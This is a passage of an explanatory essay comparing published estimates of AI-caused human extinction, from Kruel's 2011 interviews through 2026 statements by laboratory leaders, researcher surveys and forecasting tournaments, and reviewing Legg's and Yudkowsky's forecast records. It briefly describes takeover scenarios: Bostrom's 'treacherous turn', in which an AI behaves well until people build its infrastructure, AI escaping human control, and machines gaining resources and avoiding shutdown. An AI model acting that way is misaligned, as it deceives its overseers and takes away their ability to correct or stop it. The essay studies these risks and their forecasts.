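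So nearly all of his confidence came from believing that people would always be able to stop a machine. He argued that an AI depends on power stations and servers that people can smash, and that people would notice if it tried to build its own. Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", which is an answer to this argument, three years after Kruel began his series. A machine that behaved well for long enough might not have to build anything in secret, because people would build the power stations and servers for it.

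Carrier also expected people to choose to stop being *Homo sapiens* and become partly or wholly mechanical. He thought this more than 90% likely if anyone built AGI, with an even chance of it happening by the year 3000. He could therefore appear in a list of estimates as one of the most optimistic or most pessimistic forecasters, depending on which of his figures the compiler picked and whether replacement counts as extinction.

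Michael Dyer, another of Kruel's experts, was 100% sure that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". Keeping a few would prevent extinction but not an existential catastrophe.

### Tallinn's two figures

Jaan Tallinn was much more worried than most of Kruel's experts, but less precise. In a May 2011 call that he and Karnofsky wrote up, he put "the probability of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits", which could mean anything from 10% to 99%. He didn't say by when, or whether "us" meant everybody. Later in the call he also used "double digits" for the chance of a hard takeoff this century. The two figures could differ, since a hard takeoff might not be fatal.

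In a Copenhagen taxi that summer, Tallinn told Huw Price that he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. This sounds vaguer, but it can be turned into a rough number. Suppose that without AI each disease would cause about a quarter of deaths, which is roughly right for a rich country, and that AI reduces every other cause's share by the same proportion. Tallinn's figure was then about 20% if he meant either disease alone, or about 33% if he meant both together.

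That fits "double digits", but Tallinn was talking about his own death, at some point in the several decades he could expect to live, rather than human extinction. An AI accident could kill him and a million other people without causing human extinction. Price also published the remark two years later, from memory, so its exact wording shouldn't be relied on too heavily.

### No number from Yudkowsky

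Yudkowsky had taught a community to put percentages on its beliefs, but he seems not to have published one for extinction from AI before 2015. He didn't object to numbers in general. In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, he calculated that a mind a million times faster than a human one would live through a year every 31 seconds, but he didn't estimate how likely such a mind was to kill everyone.

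Yudkowsky may not have thought he needed to give a probability. He told Baez that he chose what to work on by looking for a problem that had a large effect on the world, a very uncertain outcome, a way to apply leverage, and few other people working on it. Someone can compare problems this way without knowing whether the risk is 20% or 80%. He had also told Horgan that good forecasters seldom make up specific probabilities.

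Yudkowsky could act on the danger without putting a figure on it, as Demski's story of a phone call with him in about 2008 shows. Demski was looking for a system of logic that could underlie all reasoning. Yudkowsky said that with the right logic, it might take only a year to build an AI that could raise itself to superhuman intelligence. He asked whether Demski would publish the logic if he found it. Demski said yes, so Yudkowsky wouldn't work with him. Demski then tried to calculate the risk, and concluded that carrying on was just barely justified, up to a cut-off date.

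Yudkowsky has since objected more directly to giving such estimates. In a note to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, he and Soares write that they have "concerns" about assigning a "p(doom)". This later view can't establish why he gave no number in 2011.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main early figures. "Series" means the answer comes from Kruel's interviews of 2011 to 2013 and has no more exact date. Ray Kurzweil's line from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is an example of an estimate for all dangers together.

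| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | "better than even chance of making it through" | Survival of a planet at Earth's stage | None given | None; covers every danger |
| Tallinn, May 2011 | "in double digits" | "us dying from an AGI disaster" | None given | None given |
| Legg, June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI, perhaps only if badly done |
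| Schmidhuber, June 2011 | "Low" | Badly done AI wipes people out | "the next few months" | Unclear |
| Tallinn to Price, summer 2011 | As likely as heart disease or cancer | His own death in an AI accident | His lifetime | None given |
| Karnofsky, May 2012 | Over 90% | As bad as an unfriendly AI | None given | Someone switches on a superintelligence with a checked argument that it is friendly |
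| Demski, about 2012 | About 0.1% | Extinction | None given | Badly done, roughly human-level AI |
| Nilsson, series | 0.01% | Extinction | This century | Unclear; Kruel asked about badly done AI |
| Rohrer, series | Under 1% | Extinction | None given | Badly done AI |
| Finin, series | 0.1% | Extinction | None given | Badly done AI |
| Hayes, series | Zero | Extinction | None given | Badly done AI |
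| Littman, series | "epsilon" | Extinction | None given | Badly done AI |
| Cohen, series | "near zero" | Extinction | None given | Self-modifying AI that nobody has proved harmless |
| Gacs, series | "near 1%" | Extinction | None in his answer | Much the same |
| Dyer, series | 100% | Loss of human dominance | None in his answer | Much the same |
| Carrier, series | Under 10^(−20) | Extinction against people's will | No limit | AI that people can still control |
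| Carrier, series | 33% to 67% | Extinction against people's will | No limit | AI that people can't control |

Kurzweil's figure can't be turned into an estimate for AI because it covers every way a technological civilisation might destroy itself, and he didn't divide it by cause. Even a precise figure for all risks would only set an upper limit on the risk from AI. Someone could agree with Kurzweil's odds and still attribute almost all of the danger to engineered diseases or tiny self-copying machines.

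### From "if" to "how likely"

Most of the other figures are conditional on somebody building a certain kind of AI, so calculating an overall probability also requires an estimate of how likely that is. This is easiest for Legg, who gave Kruel dates in the same interview: a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The calculation uses what he believed in 2011.

If his 5% to 50% applies to any human-level AI, the chance of extinction by about 2050 is 4.5% to 45% (0.9 × 5% to 0.9 × 50%). His other dates give 2.5% to 25% by about 2028 and 0.5% to 5% by about 2018.

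Kruel had asked about badly done AI, however, and Legg mentioned only "something like human level AI" in his answer. If he meant his range to apply only to badly made AI, the calculation must also include the chance that the AI is badly made. Let *a* be the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050, *b* the chance that it is badly made if it does, *q* the chance of extinction from a badly made one and *g* the chance from a well-made one. The overall chance is then *a*(*bq* + (1 − *b*)*g*). With *a* at 90%, *b* at 50%, *g* at zero and Legg's range for *q*, the overall chance is 2.25% to 22.5%. Legg never gave a value for *b*, so the 50% is only for illustration.

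Both versions depend on several assumptions:

- No war or other disaster stops AI research first. Kruel told Legg to assume this when giving his dates, so a real forecast would have to be somewhat lower.
- The danger is the same whenever the AI arrives. If safety research gets better with time, an AI in 2020 would be more dangerous than one in 2045, and a single range can't cover both.
- AI below the human level doesn't kill everyone first.
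- Extinction comes within a year of human-level AI or not at all. Legg gave no figure for the second year or the tenth, so his total might have been higher. The one-year allowance is also why the date is "about" 2050, since an AI that arrived in December 2050 could do its damage in 2051.

The choice of *b* matters less under Kruel's later definition. If an AGI counts as badly done unless someone has proved it harmless, and if Wang and others were right that no such proof is possible, then every self-modifying AGI is badly done. That makes *b* 100%, and the two versions give the same answer.

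After this conversion, Legg's estimate can be compared with Nilsson's, since both give the chance of extinction from AI by a certain date. Even Legg's 4.5% is 450 times Nilsson's 0.01%, although Nilsson's covers another 50 years. Dates explain very little of the gap, because the two had similar expectations about when AI would match people (Nilsson gave a 50% chance by 2050 and Legg by 2028), but they disagreed about what AI would do after that.

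Legg's estimates are also directly comparable with those conditional on someone building a dangerous kind of AI. His lowest figure is 50 times Finin's and Demski's. The real gap may be larger, because Legg counted only the first year and they set no time limit.

Tallinn's "double digits" overlaps with Legg's 4.5% to 45%, so there is no sign that they disagreed, but without a time period we can't be sure they agreed. The taxi remark, Dyer's 100% and Karnofsky's 90% each have a different outcome or condition from everything else in the table, so they can't be ranked against it. Schmidhuber's answer can't be ranked either, unless someone else gives a figure for the summer of 2011.

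Carrier's headline estimate is at least 18 orders of magnitude below Legg's, though his estimate for an AI that people can't control, 33% to 67%, overlaps with the top of Legg's range. The two roughly agreed on what such an AI would do, but Carrier was certain that nobody would ever build one.

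## How have the estimates changed since, and how do they compare with surveys?

Since 2015 many more people have given a probability that AI will end in disaster, but few of the people who gave early estimates have answered the same question twice. At different times they have talked about extinction, things going wrong, and people losing control, often in interviews where nobody defined the terms, so a new number doesn't always mean a change of mind. Over the same years, several groups surveyed AI researchers, whose typical answer is around 5%.

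### The early figures since 2015

Yudkowsky has probably moved furthest. Lists of P(doom) estimates now put him above 95%, usually without a date or a definition. He seems to have published no percentage before 2015, so nobody can calculate how far he has moved, but a bet he made in January 2017 gives some evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out everyone on the Earth's surface by 2030. If *p* is the chance that AI does so, Yudkowsky can expect to pay back (1 − *p*) × $200. Ignoring interest, the bet is good for him only if *p* is above 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, and the threshold would fall to about 35%. The bet is weak evidence of his exact odds because he also joked that Caplan's record of winning bets might help to save the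 world.

By April 2022, Yudkowsky was writing humanity's chance of survival as 0%. In his "Death with Dignity" post, which Thiel later read aloud in Oxford, he wrote that a project that doubled this chance would raise it "from 0% to 0%". He was pessimistic because AI was improving much faster than the methods for controlling it, and because he thought people would have to get a superintelligence right on the first serious attempt. But the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about what a superintelligence would do and still expect humanity to survive, because governments might stop anyone from building one.

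In 2011, Shane Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at 5% to 50%, and he has apparently never publicly updated that estimate. Some lists date it to 2025, but only because someone looked up the old interview that year. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, so the period his estimate covers may now be close.

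Jaan Tallinn doesn't seem to have made his "double digits" more exact either. In 2023 he said he had met nobody at an AI laboratory who put the risk of the next big training run "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Those were other people's estimates for a single run, whereas his 2011 estimate was his own and had no time limit. The two can still be consistent, since small risks add up. If every run carried a separate 1% risk, the total risk would be about 10% after ten runs and nearly 40% after 50.

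Elon Musk's estimates appear to have changed enormously. In November 2017 *Rolling Stone* reported that he had told staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that there was maybe a 5% to 10% chance of making AI safe. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. That October he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*.

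In 2017 Musk was estimating whether people would succeed in making AI safe. An unsafe AI need not kill everyone, so it doesn't follow that his estimate of extinction fell from over 90% to under 20%. Suppose the chance of making AI safe is 7.5%, and only an unsafe AI could end humanity. The overall risk is then 15% if an unsafe AI has about a one in six chance of doing so. Both of his estimates could therefore be true, although there is no sign that he worked them out this way.

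In July 2026 the editor of The Economist asked Musk twice whether he still believed in the 10% to 20% estimate. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript, opens with a summary in which he still holds that view, but in the exchange itself only the interviewer mentions the number. Musk answered that the risk was "not zero", and the second time he talked about the heat death of the universe. He said he had decided to look on the bright side because he couldn't see any way to stop AI, which explains his more cheerful tone but isn't a reason to think the danger has shrunk.

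Musk's newest number comes from a 23 September 2026 interview with Chinese state television's business channel, 央视财经 (2026). Asked what life would be like with a billion humanoid robots, he talked mainly about a 90% chance of prosperity and mentioned a 10% risk of being "replaced". Being replaced need not mean being killed, and the interview appeared in Chinese, so his English word may have been different. A month later he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that there was some probability that AI would threaten human existence. According to the selections from that conversation published in Chinese in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he added that he could either take part or watch, and that taking part was more interesting.

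Musk also told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and that the most likely outcome was "amazing abundance". If losing control for good counts as an existential catastrophe, even when people are comfortable, Musk's P(doom) is well above 50%.

Sam Altman has avoided giving a percentage. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In an October 2025 interview with Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer, Altman would say only that the risk was above zero and big enough to take seriously. He could have held that view throughout, so these remarks don't show whether he has become more or less worried.

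Demis Hassabis answers in much the same way. In February 2024 he said that the risk was above zero and worth researching very carefully. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a number would imply a precision nobody has, and called the risk "non-negligible". His position is consistent, and more careful than picking a number to satisfy an interviewer. But without a number, his view can be compared only with those of people like Pat Hayes, who told Alexander Kruel that the chance was zero.

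Dario Amodei has given the most figures. In July 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. On a podcast later that year, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, counting both misuse by people and failures of the AI itself. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his P(doom) at a Washington conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well".

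Those two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. So Amodei was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad, and his 25% covers more than extinction. It also isn't clearly an increase, because 25% was the top of his range in 2023 and he didn't explain why he now chose the top.

Amodei's tone has since become more urgent. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. In September he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down." In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risk "very small". That doesn't contradict his 25% estimate, since he may doubt that people will make those choices. He seems not to have published a newer percentage, and news reports in autumn 2026 still quoted the 2025 figure.

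Holden Karnofsky's entry in such lists, 10% to 90%, is easy to misread because it describes how much confidence he considered reasonable, and only if someone developed extremely powerful AI very soon. In August 2022 he wrote that, in that scenario, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Still, his view had clearly changed since his call with Tallinn in 2011.

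### One sentence that all of them could sign

On 30 May 2023 many of these people signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Legg, Tallinn, Karnofsky, Ray Kurzweil, Dustin Moskovitz and Michael Dyer, who had told Kruel that humans were certain to lose their dominance.

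The open letter that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico conference referred only to "pitfalls". Eight years later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that used the word "extinction". Its organisers said they wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. A public list of respected names also makes the subject harder to dismiss as silly.

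The statement contains no probability, however. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can sign it as honestly as someone who thinks it is 90%, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying would justify a lot of effort. Critics such as Timnit Gebru objected that some signers had themselves put billions of dollars into the companies building AI.

### Figures from outside the founders

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement, said in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018) that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was about one in six. He attributed about 10 percentage points of this to AI and 5 to biotechnology. He defined existential catastrophe unusually clearly, as anything that destroyed humanity's long-term potential, including an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny. He gave the same 10% for AI in his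 2020 book, *The Precipice*.

Ord's one in six also assumes that we will probably "get our act together" later in the century. If we carried on as we were, he said, the risk would be a third or a half. So two people who agree about the technology can give different numbers if one has more faith in governments. Ord called his figures very rough but thought them better than words, since one person might call a risk tiny and another call it important when both mean about 1%.

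Hinton has given two numbers for a different reason. In June 2024 he told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that he personally put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%. He lowered it to between 10% and 20% because many people he respected were less worried. This is a sensible way to decide what to believe, but it makes published estimates harder to average, because the lower figure already includes other people's views. Musk's 10% to 20% was partly an endorsement of Hinton's, so counting both as separate evidence would count some of the same opinions twice.

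How much depends on the definition is easiest to see from Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment and who took part in the 2012 conversation that GiveWell wrote up. In April 2023 he published several probabilities at once:

- a 22% chance that AI takes over
- a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI
- a 46% chance that humanity somehow ruins its future irreversibly within those ten years.

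Newspapers reported a 50% chance of "doom". Christiano's estimate for the broadest of these three events is more than double his estimate for the narrowest, although he held all three views on the same day.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a more alarming kind of estimate in September 2026, when he publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning about the laboratories. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His estimate has a specific outcome and a deadline, and doesn't depend on someone building a particular machine. Ord's similar percentage covered a wider range of disasters over a century. Many readers were horrified by Hubinger's figure. Axios pointed out that inside a laboratory a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that almost nobody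 would board a plane with those odds.

### What researchers say when someone asks all of them

The most quotable people get asked for their estimates most often. Surveys avoid this problem but have others, and the early ones were small.

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed the participants, asking for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI and 19% from all causes. It was also 5% from weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, which few people worry about today. Sandberg and Bostrom warned against taking the results too seriously, and people who attend a conference on catastrophic risks are more likely than most to think those risks are high.

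Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Assuming that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, each respondent divided 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave the worst outcome 18%. That average depended on who was surveyed, since people who had attended conferences on AGI gave the worst outcome 24%, three times the 8% given by those on a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

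AI Impacts then ran much larger surveys of ordinary researchers. It contacted people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it added other leading AI venues. It received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

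That stability is surprising, because the researchers did change their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. In 2022 they saw an even chance of this happening by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they saw an even chance by 2047. Most apparently expected the machines sooner without thinking them more dangerous.

The 2023 survey also tested the effect of wording by asking different groups of researchers slightly different questions. One group estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. Their median was 5% and their mean was 14.4%. A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control an AI, with no deadline, and their median was 10%. A third group estimated the chance of AI causing that outcome for any reason, also with no deadline, and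 their median was 5%. Losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The second group probably gave a higher number because their question described a story they could picture. Since wording can have such a large effect, it's hard to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

### Why the mean is nearly three times the median

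Newspapers sometimes report that researchers see a 5% risk and sometimes that they see a 14% risk, and both can come from the same survey. Suppose ten people give these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60

The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is the total, 143, divided by ten, or 14.3%. The last two answers account for 100 of the 143 points. If the most worried person had said 99% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 18.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

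The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to someone who can't tell which researchers to trust, because it is the risk that person faces if they pick one of the ten at random and assume that researcher is right. Neither figure shows how much the ten disagree. Four of them put the risk at 10% or more, and two put it at zero. Similarly, in the real survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

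### Forecasters against specialists

Publishing research on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in AI and other dangers. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, debated other teams and revised their numbers. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions they could soon check, but they couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

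The median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups argued for months and were offered money for persuading each other, but their estimates barely converged.

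The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low figure seriously. But they earned it on questions about the next year or two, mostly in politics and economics, and the tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would by then have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so that July. The specialists came closer, but this doesn't show that they are right about extinction. The institute found no general link between participants' short-term accuracy and how much they worried about the long term.

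The specialists weren't a neutral sample either, since roughly four in ten had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. Some of the specialists had probably come across the argument through the community Yudkowsky helped create, so their higher estimate isn't entirely independent of his influence.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the organisers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A good part of the disagreement was therefore about timing, since the sceptics thought that powerful AI might well end badly but expected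 this to take much longer.

The institute also found that the format of a question can matter more than who answers it. When it asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, their median answer was 5%. It then gave examples of very unlikely events to a similar group, whose median answer was about one in 15 million when they could respond in the form "one in so many". Many people who write "5%" may mean only that something is unlikely but possible.

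Asking the same people repeatedly helps show whether opinions are changing, because a different result from a new sample may only reflect who was asked. In 2025 the institute started a panel of more than 300 specialists for this purpose. The first results, from that November, covered the speed of AI progress and its effects on the economy and daily life, but not extinction.

### Are founders more worried than researchers?

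The table puts the newest individual figures next to the main group results.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, undated | Above 95% | Usually undefined; his book says everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | No deadline |
| Legg, 2011 | 5% to 50% | Extinction | Within a year of human-level AI |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No deadline |
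| Musk, September 2026 | 10% | People being "replaced" | Unclear |
| Altman, October 2025, and Hassabis, July 2025 | Above zero | Undefined | No deadline |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | The next decade |
| Ord, 2018 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | This century |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Median 5% | Extinction from superintelligent AI | 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | Within 100 years |
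| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Median 3% | Extinction from AI | 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% | Extinction from AI | 2100 |

The founders who have given numbers are mostly above the typical researcher. Amodei's 25% is five times the researchers' median of 5%, and the bottom of Legg's range equals that median. The founders are much closer to the researchers' mean of 14.4%. Musk's 10% is below it, and Amodei's 25% is less than twice as high. A large minority of researchers gave answers of 10% or more, so these founders are at the worried end of their field but well within it. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions, since "really, really badly" could include disasters that leave most people alive.

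The comparison depends heavily on which founders it includes. These men were included because of their contact with Yudkowsky's circle, so they are probably more worried than company founders in general. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a large venture capital firm, puts the risk at 0%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it below 0.01% in 2024. Even Anthropic's founders differ. Benjamin Mann, who started the company with Amodei, gave 0% to 10% in July 2025, close to an ordinary researcher's answer.

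The researchers' figures may be biased too, because most of the people AI Impacts wrote to didn't reply. In 2023 about 15% did. If 40% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, the true share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

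Nobody knows which way the bias goes. Worried researchers might be keener to answer questions about the future of AI, or they might be tired of them. AI Impacts tried to limit the bias by revealing little about the subject in its invitations and by paying participants. That should make those who reply more similar to those who don't, though busy people may still ignore the email whatever they think about AI.

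A smaller survey from 2025 suggests that experts' concern is also linked to how well they know the argument. Severin Field found that 111 AI experts fell roughly into two camps, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that they can't. Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued over the same distinction in 2011. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the argument may make people worry, as it did with Tallinn, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these two effects.

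## How were the early estimates later judged?

Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted when certain machines would appear. Some of those dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked. A forecast of extinction can never be confirmed, because nobody would be alive to confirm it.

### Legg's dates

In June 2011 Legg told Alexander Kruel that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. On December 31 he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged, and described it as a log-normal curve, which rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. The most likely year was 2025, and the average was 2028. If the curve starts in 2011, those two numbers imply a 10% chance by about 2021, 50% by about 2027 and 90% by about 2036. The curve's midpoint is close to the one he gave Kruel, but it makes a long wait much less likely.

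Legg had put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2018 at 10%, and it did not arrive. Both versions of his estimate put the chance by the end of 2026 at between 40% and 50%, so neither outcome would be strong evidence against them.

People disagree about whether AI has reached human level. In September 2026 a team of OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which hardly any human could have done. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that month that AI models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", but it also notes that AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods before it could escape human control. Legg had anticipated this problem when he told Kruel that "human level" was a vague term, since a machine would surely be better than people at some things and worse at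 others.

If everyone agrees by 2028 that human-level AI exists, Legg will have given that outcome about twice the probability that Kruel's typical expert did. Those experts put the odds at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2035, which works out at roughly 22% by 2028. That would be a good result for Legg, but one event can't show whether someone's percentages are reliable.

Legg's other forecast from that December had a firmer deadline. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, would have learned nearly all of this rather than having it programmed in, and would solve simple problems it hadn't met before. In 2019 separate programs could do each of these things to some extent, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind, Legg's company, came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could chat,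 caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but couldn't hear. Legg's date was therefore at least two and a half years too early, a small error for a forecast made before the deep-learning boom. By 2026 people could talk to an ordinary chatbot and show it things through a phone camera.

He also told Kruel, correctly, that the study of AI risk would stay "fringe" until people began to expect human-level AI in their own lifetimes.

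None of this tests his estimate of 5% to 50%, because it covers the year after human-level AI arrives, and that year hasn't started unless such AI already exists.

### Yudkowsky's misses

Yudkowsky's early record looks much worse. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI policy researcher, reviewed it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky had just published "Death with Dignity", and Garfinkel (2022) worried that readers were frightened because they trusted Yudkowsky rather than because they had weighed his arguments. The table combines forecasts that Garfinkel and others have cited against Yudkowsky.

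| Written | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 or soon after | "In less than thirty years, it will end" | If this was in the first version of the essay, time ran out in November 2026 |
| 1999 | Nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, "no later than 2010" | Wrong |
| 1999 | A war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 | Wrong |
| 1999 | A self-improving AI leaves humans behind in 2020 | Wrong |
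| 2001 | The Singularity Institute's own AI does so between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with a new insight builds "a brain in a box in a basement" | Not so far |

The forecasts about nanotechnology help explain why Yudkowsky was once in a hurry for superintelligence to arrive. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology, which could destroy the planet, and he saw no way out unless superintelligence came first. Even before he feared AI, he predicted that a new technology would probably kill everyone soon.

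Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made these forecasts, and he has since disowned them all. His website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. One critic of Garfinkel's essay compared using the forecasts to digging up somebody's school essays. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age himself, but he thought the comparison overlooked the fact that Yudkowsky had founded an institute based on his early views. The critic also pointed out, more convincingly, that Yudkowsky had followed the 2001 forecast by calling it "only a guess", which depended heavily on funding.

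The examples from after Yudkowsky's change of mind are more relevant to his present views. In the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with modest computers who find a deep insight, write an AI that can rewrite itself, and set off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky gave weak reasons for expecting this. One was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the recipe for a mind can't be very long. Garfinkel answered that a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power to run or train, as modern AI has turned out to.

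Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This is unfair. Garfinkel's own footnote shows that Hanson suggested the figure, and that Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right except at the very end of the process, after "some number of years" of build-up.

According to the essay, Yudkowsky published no probability of extinction at the time, but he later recalled that in the early 2010s his own had been "around the 50% range". If he remembers correctly, his estimate has risen from about 50% to above 95%. Garfinkel believed the early arguments had too many gaps to support even the 50% estimate, since they usually relied on a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers no longer expect.

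He made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they were trying to get the highest average score on some scale. Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent machine would avoid inconsistent choices, because others could exploit them, so it would behave like the single-minded paperclip maker. The usual objection is that almost any behaviour, including sitting still, gets the highest score on some scale, so no one can use the theorem to tell which machines are dangerous. Several of Yudkowsky's allies still think the argument is sound.

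Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also saw around a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had so much respect and often drew attention to his own successes. A reader of Garfinkel's link-post on LessWrong asked why he didn't use examples that weren't cherry-picked. Nobody seems to have done so thoroughly, and it would be hard because Yudkowsky has mostly avoided forecasts that anyone could score. Yudkowsky once explained that he feared "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions".

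### What his defenders said

Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the essay before it was published, and his best answers are elsewhere. He has claimed that events have supported his side of the 2008 debate more than Hanson's, which is partly true. Hanson expected AI to consist of many separate modules full of hand-collected knowledge, and he praised Cyc, a project that tried to write down common sense as millions of rules. Cyc now looks like a dead end. Today's systems use a few simple, general methods for almost everything, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But those methods need huge amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had said would matter, and they have come from some of the world's largest companies rather than from a small team.

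Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly learned from his failed predictions, but Yudkowsky had written about them a little, in an imaginary conversation about "a certain teenaged futurist" who predicted nanowar before 2015. There he objects to people who get something wrong when young and then assume that nobody else can do better. He also says that the teenager at least made clear mistakes that he could notice, instead of protecting himself with very wide ranges. This is a fair defence of his early predictions, but he has since given a risk above 95% with no date, which is even harder to prove wrong than a wide range.

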